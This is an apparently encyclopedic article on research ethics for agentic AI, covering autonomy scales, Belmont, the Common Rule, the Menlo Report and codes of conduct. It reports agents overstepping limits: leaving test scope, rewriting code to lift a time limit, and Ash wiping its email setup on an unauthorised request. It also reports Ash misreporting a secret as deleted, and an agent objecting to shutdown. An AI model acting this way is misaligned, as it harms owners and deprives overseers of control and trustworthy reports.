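# Ethical guidelines for research on autonomous and agentic AI systems

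## What counts as research on agentic AI, and where do its ethical rules come from?

Ethical guidelines for research on autonomous and agentic AI systems are principles and rules for researchers who build, test or use software that can act on the world by itself. Such software can send email, publish code and log in to other people's computers, so a badly run experiment may affect people who have never heard of it. No single document covers the field, so researchers work under principles from the 1970s for medical and behavioural research, a 2012 adaptation of those principles for computer security, the codes of engineering societies, and newer rules from governments, funders and AI companies.

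### Agents and autonomy

*The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares existing definitions of agentic AI. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) quote its description of AI agents as systems that can "perceive and act upon their environment with a degree of autonomy". They use tools as needed to reach specific goals and adapt when inputs or circumstances change.

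A chatbot can draft an email asking to move a dentist's appointment. An agent can also use tools, in this case a calendar and a mail program, to find a free afternoon, write to the practice, read the reply and try another slot if the first has gone.

The OECD's experts reserve the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide up a complex task and work on it for long periods with little supervision (*Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site). In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and found that their definitions still differ. Here, "agent" can refer to either a single agent or a coordinated group, since the ethical questions arise with both.

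Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Engineers have graded it for decades, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed a five-level scale for agents that names each level after the user's role. For the dentist's appointment, the levels are as follows.

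| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests a free afternoon or a sentence for the email; the user does the rest |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work; the user can edit anything or take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks the user which afternoons would suit |
| 4 | Approver | Does everything, but stops for permission at risky steps, such as accepting a cancellation fee |
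| 5 | Observer | Rebooks the appointment unsupervised; the user can only watch |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. In their worked example, they changed only the user's role and kept the model, its tools, the computer and the user's request the same. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An experimenter therefore has to decide both what the agent can access and how often a person must approve its actions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels of autonomy and ties the higher ones to stricter controls.

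Grading autonomy by design has a weakness, at least for research, because an agent that finds a way out of its test environment has more freedom than its designers intended. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead defines a fully autonomous agent by capability, as one that can write and execute its own code beyond the limits its makers set in advance. Both measures matter, because an agent designed for level 3 can still be capable of a good deal more.

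### Building, testing and using agents

Research on agents can mean three activities, and different rules apply to each.

The most familiar kind of research on agentic AI is using an agent to do research. A biologist might have one search the literature or write analysis code. The main worry is the integrity of the resulting science, which the European Commission's guidelines address. Under these guidelines, researchers and their institutions should stay accountable for the output, protect confidential material, and disclose how they used AI.

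The risk in testing an agent comes from its effects on the outside world rather than from the published paper. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a transcript is the record of what the agent wrote and did in that run. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs from its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also uses the terms sandbox and scope. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from real systems. The scope is the set of targets, actions and networks that the experiment permits. A sandbox is a technical barrier and a scope is an instruction, so either can fail without the other. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, left agent evaluations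 out of its best-practice document partly because configuring sandboxes raises separate questions.

Building an agent raises the prior question of whether it should be built at all. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* argues that developers should stop at semi-autonomous systems, where people keep some control and the balance of risk and benefit is better. Building and testing are hard to separate, though, because developers now train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks in practice environments. A training run can therefore go wrong in much the same way as a test. When Anthropic paused some of its evaluations in the summer of 2026, it also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

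### Belmont and the legal "human subject"

The ethical rules for research on agentic AI come from rules about experiments on people. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg trials produced a set of standards for judging doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and many later codes followed that model. In 1974 the US Congress created a national commission to identify the principles behind such codes, and the commission published its conclusions in April 1979 as the Belmont Report (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*).

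Specific rules often fail to fit complicated cases, and they sometimes conflict. The commission therefore named three broader principles that give people a basis for writing and criticising rules. Its reasoning still holds for a field as new as agentic AI research.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able. In practice, it requires informed consent, which means that people join a study voluntarily and know what it involves. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms. Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens, so it governs how researchers select their subjects.

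The commission acknowledged that beneficence was complicated. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard held that researchers should not injure anyone, whatever the benefit to others. The commission replied that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that learning this may expose people to risk. Anyone who tests whether an AI agent is dangerous faces the same problem.

Belmont supplied the ideas behind the Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subject research, which dates from 1991. HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies issued the current version, in force since July 2018. A great deal depends on whom it protects. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator, in the course of research, does either of two things:

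- obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses, studies or analyses them; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates private information, or biological samples, that can readily be traced to the person.

"Intervention" includes changing someone's surroundings for research. "Interaction" means communication or personal contact between an investigator and a subject. Information is private if it concerns behaviour that someone could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record. It is also private if someone gave it for one purpose and could expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record.

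Suppose an agent under test emails a stranger. The stranger is a living individual, but the experiment is about the agent, and it is arguable whether any "interaction" has taken place. The regulation refers to contact between investigator and subject. An agent is not an investigator, but it could be seen as the investigator's instrument, much like a mailed questionnaire. If the researchers then analyse the stranger's reply, the case for calling the stranger a subject becomes much stronger. A company or hospital whose computers the agent enters cannot be a subject, because it is not a living individual, but the people whose records are on those computers might be.

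The rule also covers only research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a company testing its own agent with its own money will ordinarily fall outside it. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. This definition expressly includes testing and evaluation, but a test that serves only to decide whether one product is ready for release may not qualify. If the rule applies to a federally supported study and no exemption or waiver is available, an institutional review board (IRB), the American form of ethics review board, must approve the study before it starts.

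### The Menlo Report and the engineers' codes

Well before anyone tested AI agents, computer security researchers were studying live malware and networks of hijacked home computers. Their work could hurt people who were seldom "human subjects" in the ordinary sense. According to *Four principles*, a chapter of *Bit by Bit*, ethical failures in the field led the US Department of Homeland Security to convene a group in 2010 to write an ethical framework for it. The group produced *The Menlo Report* (2012), by Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues.

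The group kept Belmont's three principles but broadened them. It extended respect for persons to people who are not the targets of the research but are affected by it. Under beneficence, researchers had to systematically consider everyone with a stake, including network owners and criminals who might read the published results. Under justice, they could not target particular populations merely because those populations were convenient.

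The group then added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest, which the Belmont Report had left implicit. Under this principle, researchers should check which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for their actions. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues thought online research needed an explicit principle because many laws may apply at once, laws conflict across borders, the affected people are hard to identify, and what is legal may differ from what serves the public.

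Their bigger departure was to propose that whether ethics applies at all should depend on a study's "human-harming potential" rather than on whether it involves human subjects. They also read the Common Rule generously, arguing that "intervention" could include manipulating somebody's computer and that the rule's purpose was to protect anyone whom research might harm. That reading was based on the text before the 2018 revision, which added the condition that the investigator must also use, study or analyse what the intervention yields. The added condition makes their reading somewhat harder to sustain.

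One example in *The Menlo Report* closely resembles research on agents. A researcher runs live malicious software on a private machine, behind several layers of protection, to see how it communicates with the criminals who control it. The software could still escape and infect other computers, but the report does not forbid the work for that reason. It says the researcher should weigh this risk against the risks users already face every day and the value of the knowledge, and should prepare in advance a list of whom to notify if something goes wrong. The comparison is imperfect because malicious software of that period did not search for new ways around an obstacle.

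Engineers also have obligations from their professional societies. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) both hold their members to codes that put the public's welfare first. These codes bind members rather than projects, so they still apply to an engineer at a private company where the Common Rule does not. Not everything a society publishes is binding. When the IEEE released *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2017, Social Science Space (2017) described it as a set of recommendations open to public feedback. In *Research ethics guidelines*, Brey (2022) proposed separate guidance for researchers in engineering and in computer science, building on a European standards document for ethics committees.

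### Kinds of instrument

The term "ethical guideline" covers rules that differ greatly in how binding they are. These differences matter because researchers are under pressure to publish quickly, win tenure and deliver on grants, which can conflict with ethical care (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*).

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
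|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures and government departments | Everyone the law covers; for the Common Rule, institutions doing covered research | Under the Common Rule, loss of the board's approval or of federal support; under other laws, lawsuits or prosecution |
| Funder's condition | Research councils, agencies, foundations | Grant holders and their institutions | Loss of the grant |
| Professional code | Societies such as the ACM and the IEEE | Members | Discipline, at worst expulsion |
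| Conference rule | Conference organisers | Authors who submit papers | Rejection of the paper |
| Company policy | AI developers | Staff, and outside testers who sign up to it | An early end to the run, or loss of access to the model |
| Voluntary guideline | Governments, standards bodies, groups of researchers | Nobody directly | Nothing directly; criticism from peers |

The categories overlap. The Common Rule is law, but it works largely through funding, because a federal department may support covered research only at institutions that have promised in writing to comply. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) sets out both principles and terms and conditions in its *Research ethics guidance*, so applicants receive advice and obligations together.

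Ethical rules for AI most commonly take the form of voluntary guidelines. The European Commission describes its own guidelines as non-binding and gives precedence to any specific legal or policy requirement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agent systems. *The Menlo Report* does not recommend an enforcement mechanism. Voluntary guidelines can later become the basis for binding rules, as Belmont's principles did when federal departments built the Common Rule on them twelve years later.

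Company policies can take effect faster than any of these. In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. One is that a monitor should alert a person and end the run if an agent leaves its scope. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations after a series of incidents and resumed them once the practices were in place. It can press for these practices because it controls access to the model, but it also wrote the policy and can rewrite it. Conferences set their rules independently of the laboratory, but their organisers see the paper only after the experiment is over.

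The Common Rule and funder's conditions usually don't apply to a privately funded agent test in the United States. Company policy, any codes the individual engineers have accepted, and the general law still do. *The Menlo Report* warns that privacy and trespass statutes can forbid entering a system without its owner's consent, even when an ethics board has waived the need to ask.

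## What do the codes ask of researchers, and on what grounds?

Under nearly all codes of ethics for AI research, researchers should prevent harm, protect privacy, treat people fairly and be open about how a system works. The codes agree much less on what those duties mean for someone running an experiment, and few were written with agents in mind.

Six codes show the range of duties set for researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* came out of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California. Five of the 23 principles concern research. Under them, researchers should aim at beneficial intelligence rather than "undirected intelligence", and investment in AI should come with funding for work on its beneficial use, including work in law, ethics and economics. Researchers should also talk to policymakers, build a culture of cooperation and trust, and work with rival teams to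 avoid cutting corners on safety. These duties apply to the field as a whole and include almost no guidance on how to run a single experiment.

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (first full edition, 2019) sets out eight general principles, from human rights to competence, for people who create and operate autonomous systems. The *Statement on research ethics in artificial intelligence* (2019), from Norway's National Committee for Research Ethics in Science and Technology (NENT), is written for researchers and their institutions and lists nine duties. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) turns six principles into detailed requirements for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Many of these requirements use the word MUST in capitals, but applicants do not have to follow the guidance.

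NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, adopted a code for its authors in April 2023 and may reject work that violates it. It still expects reviewers to read submissions with the code in mind (NeurIPS, 2026). Only the Safer Agentic AI guidelines deal specifically with agents. A group of specialists in AI, law, ethics and safety engineering developed them, and Watson and Hessami expanded them into a book, *Safer Agentic AI*, for policymakers, developers and business leaders.

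### Common duties and rare ones

All six codes include duties to prevent harm and to be transparent. Five also include privacy, which is not among the nine focus areas of the sixth, the Safer Agentic AI guidelines.

The codes use the same words for different demands, and transparency is the clearest example. IEEE wants the basis of any particular decision to be discoverable. The Future of Life Institute wants people to be able to find out why a system caused harm. NENT asks researchers to aim for "glass boxes", systems that people can inspect, and to justify building anything else. Dainow and Brey require developers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI system, and to plan how others can trace its behaviour later. For NeurIPS, transparency mostly means giving other researchers enough detail to reproduce a result. A team could meet one of these demands and fail another. For example,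 a log of every email an agent sent makes its actions traceable but may not show why it sent them.

The codes differ just as much on fairness. The Future of Life Institute focuses on sharing the wealth that AI creates, Dainow and Brey mainly on biased data and designs, and NENT partly on who gets access to research data. NeurIPS also covers bias, and it requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the minimum hourly rate in the workers' region.

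Some duties appear in only one or two of the codes:

- Rival teams should cooperate to avoid a race that lowers safety standards (Future of Life Institute).
- Researchers should give the public a balanced picture of risks and opportunities, because they know best how far the technology has come (NENT).
- Developers must not deliberately encourage attachment or addiction to a system (Dainow and Brey).
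- Developers should have protocols for ending a task and retiring a system (Watson and Hessami).

The last of these matters a good deal for agents because, unlike a chatbot, which stops when it has answered, an agent may carry on until it reaches its goal or somebody stops it. Dainow and Brey require something similar, a written account of how a team will detect and stop a system's undesirable effects and prevent them from recurring.

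### Autonomy and human oversight

"Autonomy" has two meanings in these codes. Dainow and Brey use it to mean people's ability to think and decide for themselves, which an AI system must not undermine. NENT and IEEE also write about the autonomy of systems, which they treat as a source of risk. NENT argues that the more adaptive and autonomous a system is, the harder it is to control and the harder it is to say who is responsible for it.

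The codes differ more on human oversight than on any other common duty.

| Code | Rule on human oversight | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Humans choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI | Delegation is allowed if humans choose it |
| IEEE | Systems always stay subordinate to human judgment and control | None |
| NENT | People keep ultimate control and moral responsibility | On a milder reading, a reliable system can act without a person in every decision |
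| Dainow and Brey | Systems must allow human oversight and control | "Compelling reasons" that oversight is unnecessary |
| NeurIPS | None | Not applicable |
| Watson and Hessami | Developers need control mechanisms and a framework for oversight | None among the nine focus areas |

NENT discusses meaningful human control, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. "Meaningful" often refers to whether a person has enough time to step in and override the machine. In the strict sense of "human control", an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. In the milder sense, it is enough that designers have made the system reliable and predictable.

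On the five-level scale of Feng and colleagues, the strict sense would allow an agent that stops for permission at risky steps (level 4) but not one that a person can only watch (level 5). The milder sense would allow either, as long as it behaves predictably. But researchers test a new agent largely because they do not yet know whether it does, so they probably cannot rely on the milder sense at the start of a study.

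The exception Dainow and Brey allow to their general rule on oversight is narrow. A team that wants to do without oversight still has to explain how people will understand the system's decisions and what mechanisms will let them override it. Under a separate rule, which has no such exception, a system must never make decisions about fundamental personal matters, such as someone's health or private life, without both human oversight and a chance of redress.

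The NeurIPS code has no rule on oversight. It is mainly about datasets, the treatment of participants, and the consequences of publishing a method. These topics cover most of what can go wrong with a model that only answers questions, but an agent can also do damage during the experiment, before there is any paper to publish.

### How much agreement is there?

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) tried to measure how far AI guidelines agree in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*. They searched for published guidelines, found 84, and coded the text of each by theme, which gave them eleven broad principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in 6.

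They also found that documents with the same principle often differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out. On responsibility, for example, some guidelines stated that only humans can be accountable for what a machine does, while others allowed for holding the AI itself accountable. This difference matters when an agent does something its makers did not intend.

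The survey predates today's agents, so it is now a historical record. Corrêa and colleagues (2023) later reviewed 200 documents in *Worldwide AI ethics* and identified at least 17 principles. Transparency was again the most common.

These counts probably overstate the agreement, because people who write codes read each other's. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026), the code of a European machine-learning conference, says it draws on the code of another conference, ICLR, and through it on a European code on research integrity and the code of an AI society, which had adapted the ACM's. NENT reviewed the Asilomar principles and an earlier draft of IEEE's document before writing its statement. Dainow and Brey built on the work of an EU expert group and drew on IEEE and the OECD. When one document borrows a principle from another, the second appearance is weak evidence of independent agreement.

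### The grounds for the duties

The codes often list duties without much argument. The reasons behind these duties are preventing harm, respecting persons, sharing risk fairly, and keeping the public's trust in science. The first three are close to the principles of the Belmont Report.

**Preventing harm** supports the most duties, including safety checks, security, human oversight and precautions against misuse. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji (2023), in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, argued that researchers can often reduce harm through practical improvements such as better documentation and more careful release of models. NENT adds the precautionary principle, under which people should act to avoid unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". The principle does not apply when nobody has any real idea what might happen, so a vague feeling that AI research might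 end badly would not be enough to invoke it. It would apply to testing an agent with an email account, because the agent could plausibly send something harmful to a stranger.

**Respect for persons** is a reason to require consent, privacy and honesty. NENT puts it in terms of dignity, saying that people are ends in themselves and that nobody should treat them merely as a means. This applies even when nobody is hurt. If a stranger spends a pleasant hour writing to an agent they believe is a person, they may be no worse off, but the researchers have used that hour for their own purposes without asking.

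**Fairness in who bears risk** is part of Belmont's principle of justice. Most AI codes instead use fairness to mean that a finished system treats groups equally. The older meaning remains in NeurIPS's rule on pay and in NENT's demand that the people most affected by a decision have a voice in it. That meaning is arguably more useful for agent experiments, because a laboratory gains knowledge, and perhaps a product, from a test whose mistakes may harm people outside the laboratory.

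**Public trust** is a reason to require open methods, honest statements of uncertainty and proper records. IEEE argues that people will not trust autonomous systems unless someone can show that the systems work. This ground is weak on its own because a team could also protect public trust by hiding a failure. It supports openness only if the aim is to deserve trust, and whether a team deserves trust depends on how well it meets the other three grounds.

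For agent research, the most serious conflict among these grounds is between preventing harm and respecting persons. The most realistic test of whether an agent would deceive people once it is on sale uses participants who do not know they are in a test. Telling them respects their choice but may change how they behave, making the results less useful for protecting everyone else. Dainow and Brey put respect for the participants first, banning deception with no exception for valuable research. NeurIPS leaves the question to the researchers' own institution.

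Protecting privacy can also make unfair treatment harder to detect. To check whether an agent treats ethnic groups differently, a team needs to know the ethnicity of the people the agent dealt with, which the team would otherwise have good reason not to collect. Dainow and Brey warn that nobody should use data minimisation, the rule against gathering more personal data than necessary, to hide bias. They do not say how much data a bias check justifies.

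Openness can also conflict with preventing harm. NeurIPS tells authors to make code and models available for outside scrutiny and to put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse. Both rules are sensible, but the ethics code does not rank them.

### An agent that bargains with real shops

An example shows how much guidance the codes can give a researcher. Suppose a university team wants to know whether an agent can bargain as well as a person. It gives the agent an email account and has it ask 200 small shops for their best price on a second-hand bicycle. The shops will not know that the buyer is an AI system. The team will study their replies and does not intend to buy anything.

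The guidance by Dainow and Brey and the NeurIPS code are the most detailed of the six, so they are a fair test.

| Question | Dainow and Brey | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent pose as a person or invent a rival offer? | No. It must not deceive or manipulate anyone it affects | No rule for the experiment itself; authors should discuss whether the method could help fraudsters |
| Does the study need ethics approval? | No such rule; the proposal should assess the ethical risks | Yes, if the institution has a process for it; otherwise an informal equivalent will do |
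| Do the shops have to consent? | No general rule, but data protection law applies | For a dataset of real people's data, authors should get explicit consent or explain why they could not |
| Does a person have to supervise the agent? | Yes, unless there are compelling reasons not to | No rule |
| Does the team owe the shops money? | No rule | Yes, if the staff are research participants |
| Can a shop complain? | The team should consider how outsiders can complain and get an answer | Only through a hotline for breaches of the code |
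| How many shops may the agent contact, and how often? | No rule | No rule |

Dainow and Brey say that "end-users" must know they are dealing with an AI system. In this study the end-user is whoever the agent bargains for, so a shopkeeper does not obviously qualify. But two of Dainow and Brey's other rules expressly cover "others affected" by the system too. One bans deception, and the other requires giving these people understandable information about the AI's logic and its likely consequences for them. It would be hard to give a shopkeeper that information without revealing that the buyer is an AI.

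The ban on deception also covers the price inquiry itself, which the team may not have considered. A shopkeeper who answers a question about price assumes that the person asking might buy. If the team has already decided not to buy, the inquiry is misleading even if every sentence in the agent's emails is true. Under Dainow and Brey's guidance, then, the study cannot go ahead as planned. The team could have the agent say that it is an AI system in a university study and that no sale will follow. This would fix the problem but make the bargaining less realistic.

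The NeurIPS code could allow the experiment that Dainow and Brey's guidance rules out. The code applies to direct interactions "between a technical system and human participants", which is broader than the US Common Rule's reference to contact between an investigator and a subject. It does not define a participant, but someone whose replies are a study's data would seem to be one, in which case the team must go through its institution's process. If the ethics board decides that the study is outside its remit, or allows it to proceed without disclosure, the team has met the code's requirement on this point and could run the experiment.

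NeurIPS requires appropriate compensation for all human participants, a rule presumably written with crowdworkers in mind. When an agent emails a shop, the assistants are already paid for the time they spend on its messages, so the loss falls on the owner, who may never have seen them. The code does not settle whether the research team should pay the assistants or the owner.

Neither code distinguishes the trivial burden of one polite email to each shop from the greater burden of an agent haggling for a week with a business run by one person. The codes also do not address what happens if the agent agrees to a price and the shop turns another customer away. Dainow and Brey require that people be able to control the agent, which would let the team have someone approve any offer before it goes out, but they do not require this approval.

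### Can principles guide conduct?

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that such gaps should be expected. Many AI codes resemble the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt argued that those principles depend on features of medicine to work as well as they do. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and owe the patient a duty of loyalty. They have a long professional history that shows what good conduct looks like, and established methods for turning principles into decisions. Courts and licensing bodies can hold them to account. AI developers have little of this, and they usually work for a company whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect. Mittelstadt also worried that agreement on words like "fairness" hides disagreements that emerge only when somebody has to make a decision.

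The bicycle study partly supports this. Two codes that both aim to prevent harm and protect people differ on whether the agent may hide what it is, and neither helps decide the number of emails. But vagueness is a problem with particular clauses, and it is much worse in some than in others. The ban on deceiving anyone affected by a system is precise enough to rule out the original design, and a researcher can see that without a committee.

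The usual reply to Mittelstadt is that principles need accompanying procedures. Dainow and Brey offer the fullest example. They assign ethical tasks to each of six project stages: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, preparing data, detailed development, and testing. In the first stage, the team compares its aims with the principles and drops the project if the two are fundamentally incompatible. Later it designs ways for people to override the system and for outsiders to report problems. In the final stage it tests the system against the ethical requirements, and a system that works but fails them does not count as finished.

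Reviewing the bicycle study's objectives would have brought up the deception before the agent sent any email. NENT's general reason for reviewing objectives early is the Collingridge dilemma. At first, nobody knows enough about a technology's consequences to control it well, and by the time the consequences are clear, it is often too late to change course.

IEEE's *Methodologies to Guide Ethical Research and Design*, a chapter of the 2017 draft, proposed that companies agree in advance on "red flags", such as data about children, that trigger a formal review. It also proposed that companies set up ethics boards for their AI research and that engineers be required to document a system's limitations and risks.

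Mittelstadt recommended that developers treat ethics as a continuing process, so he would not object to most of this, and the disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests. The harder question is whether the procedures are good enough. The same IEEE chapter warned that ethics committees lacked expertise in autonomous systems, and that regulations might exclude AI research on technical legal grounds regardless of the harm it could do. NeurIPS's fallback, an informal review by peers, might amount to asking a colleague for an opinion. A procedure settles who decides and when, but if the principle they must apply is vague, a committee can have as much trouble deciding as a lone researcher. Whether review changes what researchers do is a separate, empirical question.

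### Does the agent have interests of its own?

The duties discussed so far are owed to people, and sometimes to animals and the environment. Some philosophers and AI companies think researchers may also owe something to the systems they study. This matters in practice because tests of agents can involve threats, abuse or impossible tasks, and a team may repeat these tests thousands of times.

The older codes contain little about the legal and ethical status of AI. IEEE says that autonomous systems should not have rights equal to human rights "for the foreseeable future", which does not rule out lesser consideration. The Future of Life Institute treats the question as a topic that deserves research funding.

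Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, go much further. They argue that conscious AI may be possible now or in the near future, that conscious systems would arguably deserve moral consideration, and that developers could create them by accident. For that reason they think any organisation building advanced AI needs a policy, including those with no interest in consciousness. They propose five principles:

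- **Objectives:** research on AI consciousness should aim to prevent the mistreatment of conscious systems and to understand the benefits and risks of building them.
- **Development:** organisations should build conscious systems only if doing so serves those aims substantially and they have effective ways to minimise suffering.
- **Phased approach:** work should proceed gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts.
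- **Knowledge sharing:** researchers should share results openly, except information that would help irresponsible people create conscious systems that might suffer.
- **Communication:** researchers should admit how uncertain the subject is and avoid overconfident claims in either direction.

In a more limited step, Anthropic announced on October 8 that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from November 12, according to *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (Business Standard, October 2026). Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark creative themes or research. It therefore does not restrict experimenters, but the word "needless" suggests that they could ask whether a cruel test is necessary.

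Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposes this approach. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, so there is nothing to protect. He also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he believes that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, December 2026).

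These two arguments need separate answers. Whether AI systems can suffer is an open question in science and philosophy, and Suleyman is more confident than Butlin and Lappas think the evidence allows. NENT's threshold for precaution is one way to frame the dispute. Butlin and Lappas in effect treat suffering in AI systems as plausible but uncertain, which would call for some care, while Suleyman denies that it is plausible.

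The argument about control is a prediction about what happens when developers teach models certain things, and it could be right even if some AI systems do suffer. It is an argument against training models that way, but a much weaker one against restraint by experimenters, because a researcher can leave out a pointlessly cruel test without telling any model that its welfare matters.

Researchers would have to give up more to take an agent's possible interests into account in some cases than in others. If two designs answer the same question and one of them involves prolonged abuse, researchers lose almost nothing by choosing the other. But letting an agent continue because it objects to being stopped would conflict directly with IEEE's rule that systems stay subordinate to human control, and it could put people at risk for the sake of interests that may not exist.

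## Why is an agent riskier to study than a model that only answers?

A model that only answers questions produces text, which researchers can read, delete and generate again. An agent also takes actions, some of which may affect people outside the laboratory before anyone has read the transcript. It can also go wrong in ways that have no close equivalent in a chatbot.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, drew up an early list of the properties that make software more agentic. They avoided a yes-or-no definition and chose four properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

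- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no person in between;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues argued that such systems can cause harm even without bugs, because developers do not fully control how the systems behave. They also argued that this lack of control does not shift responsibility away from people.

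Much of this was a forecast in 2023, and later experiments have confirmed a good part of it. Direct action, open-ended goals and long tasks have each caused failures in working agents. Chan and colleagues also expected slower harms, such as communities losing the power to govern themselves, which short laboratory studies can hardly detect. Their four properties leave out two sources of risk: an agent's mistakes about whether its surroundings are real, and agents' influence on one another.

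### Acting instead of advising

Many of the clearest cases come from *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). They set up six agents with OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent had an owner, an email account and its own isolated virtual machine, where it could run any command and rewrite its operating instructions. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The paper contains eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents resisted.

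The study does not measure how often such failures happen, because one example was enough for its purpose. The team also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people message an agent directly. A more careful setup would probably have had fewer failures.

An agent can carry out a bad idea that a chatbot could only suggest. In one case, a researcher gave an agent called Ash a made-up password to keep secret, then pressed Ash to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup and did so once the researcher approved, though the researcher had no authority over it. Ash's owner had to reinstall the mail software by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the password was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website.

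Researchers can test a model's judgment in chat without risk of breaking anything, but the model may act differently when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared the two settings using five open models and 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in a plain chat version and in versions where the model had tools, such as one for retrieving a patient's record. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary prompting. Adding explicit safety reminders reduced this rate but did not eliminate the problem. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate fell from 37% to 11%.

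The chat and tool versions differed somewhat in wording, which may explain part of the gap, and all five models were well behind the current leading models. But *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes the same split in other open models, which made the tool call and then declined the request in words. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP: Text Safety Does Not Transfer to Tool-Call Safety in LLM Agents* that people can filter or ignore a harmful answer, whereas a forbidden action may be irreversible as soon as the agent takes it.

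Researchers who want to know what an agent will do therefore have to let it try to act. They can limit the danger by checking the attempted tool call against fixed rules, as Gupta and colleagues did, but a test that stops at the call cannot show what the agent would have done next.

### Goals that leave the means open

An agent is useful largely because its user does not have to spell out every step, so the user may not foresee the steps it takes. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI research assistant that tried to rewrite the code to remove a strict time limit on its task.

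Harmless requests can have the same problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent's owners told it to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept replying to messages it had already answered, because nobody had said when to stop. In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep monitoring a file for changes. Ash started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down later, but it didn't stop the two programs it had already started.

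More detailed instructions can prevent particular mistakes, but an agent that needs an instruction for every case has little autonomy. Gabriel and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in how many questions an agent asks, since asking too few may lead to serious mistakes and asking too many makes the agent inconvenient to use.

An experiment on an agent is harder to plan because researchers can't list the agent's actions in advance. They can specify its goal, tools and scope. In a drug trial, by comparison, researchers can write down beforehand what they will do to each participant.

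### Errors over long chains of steps

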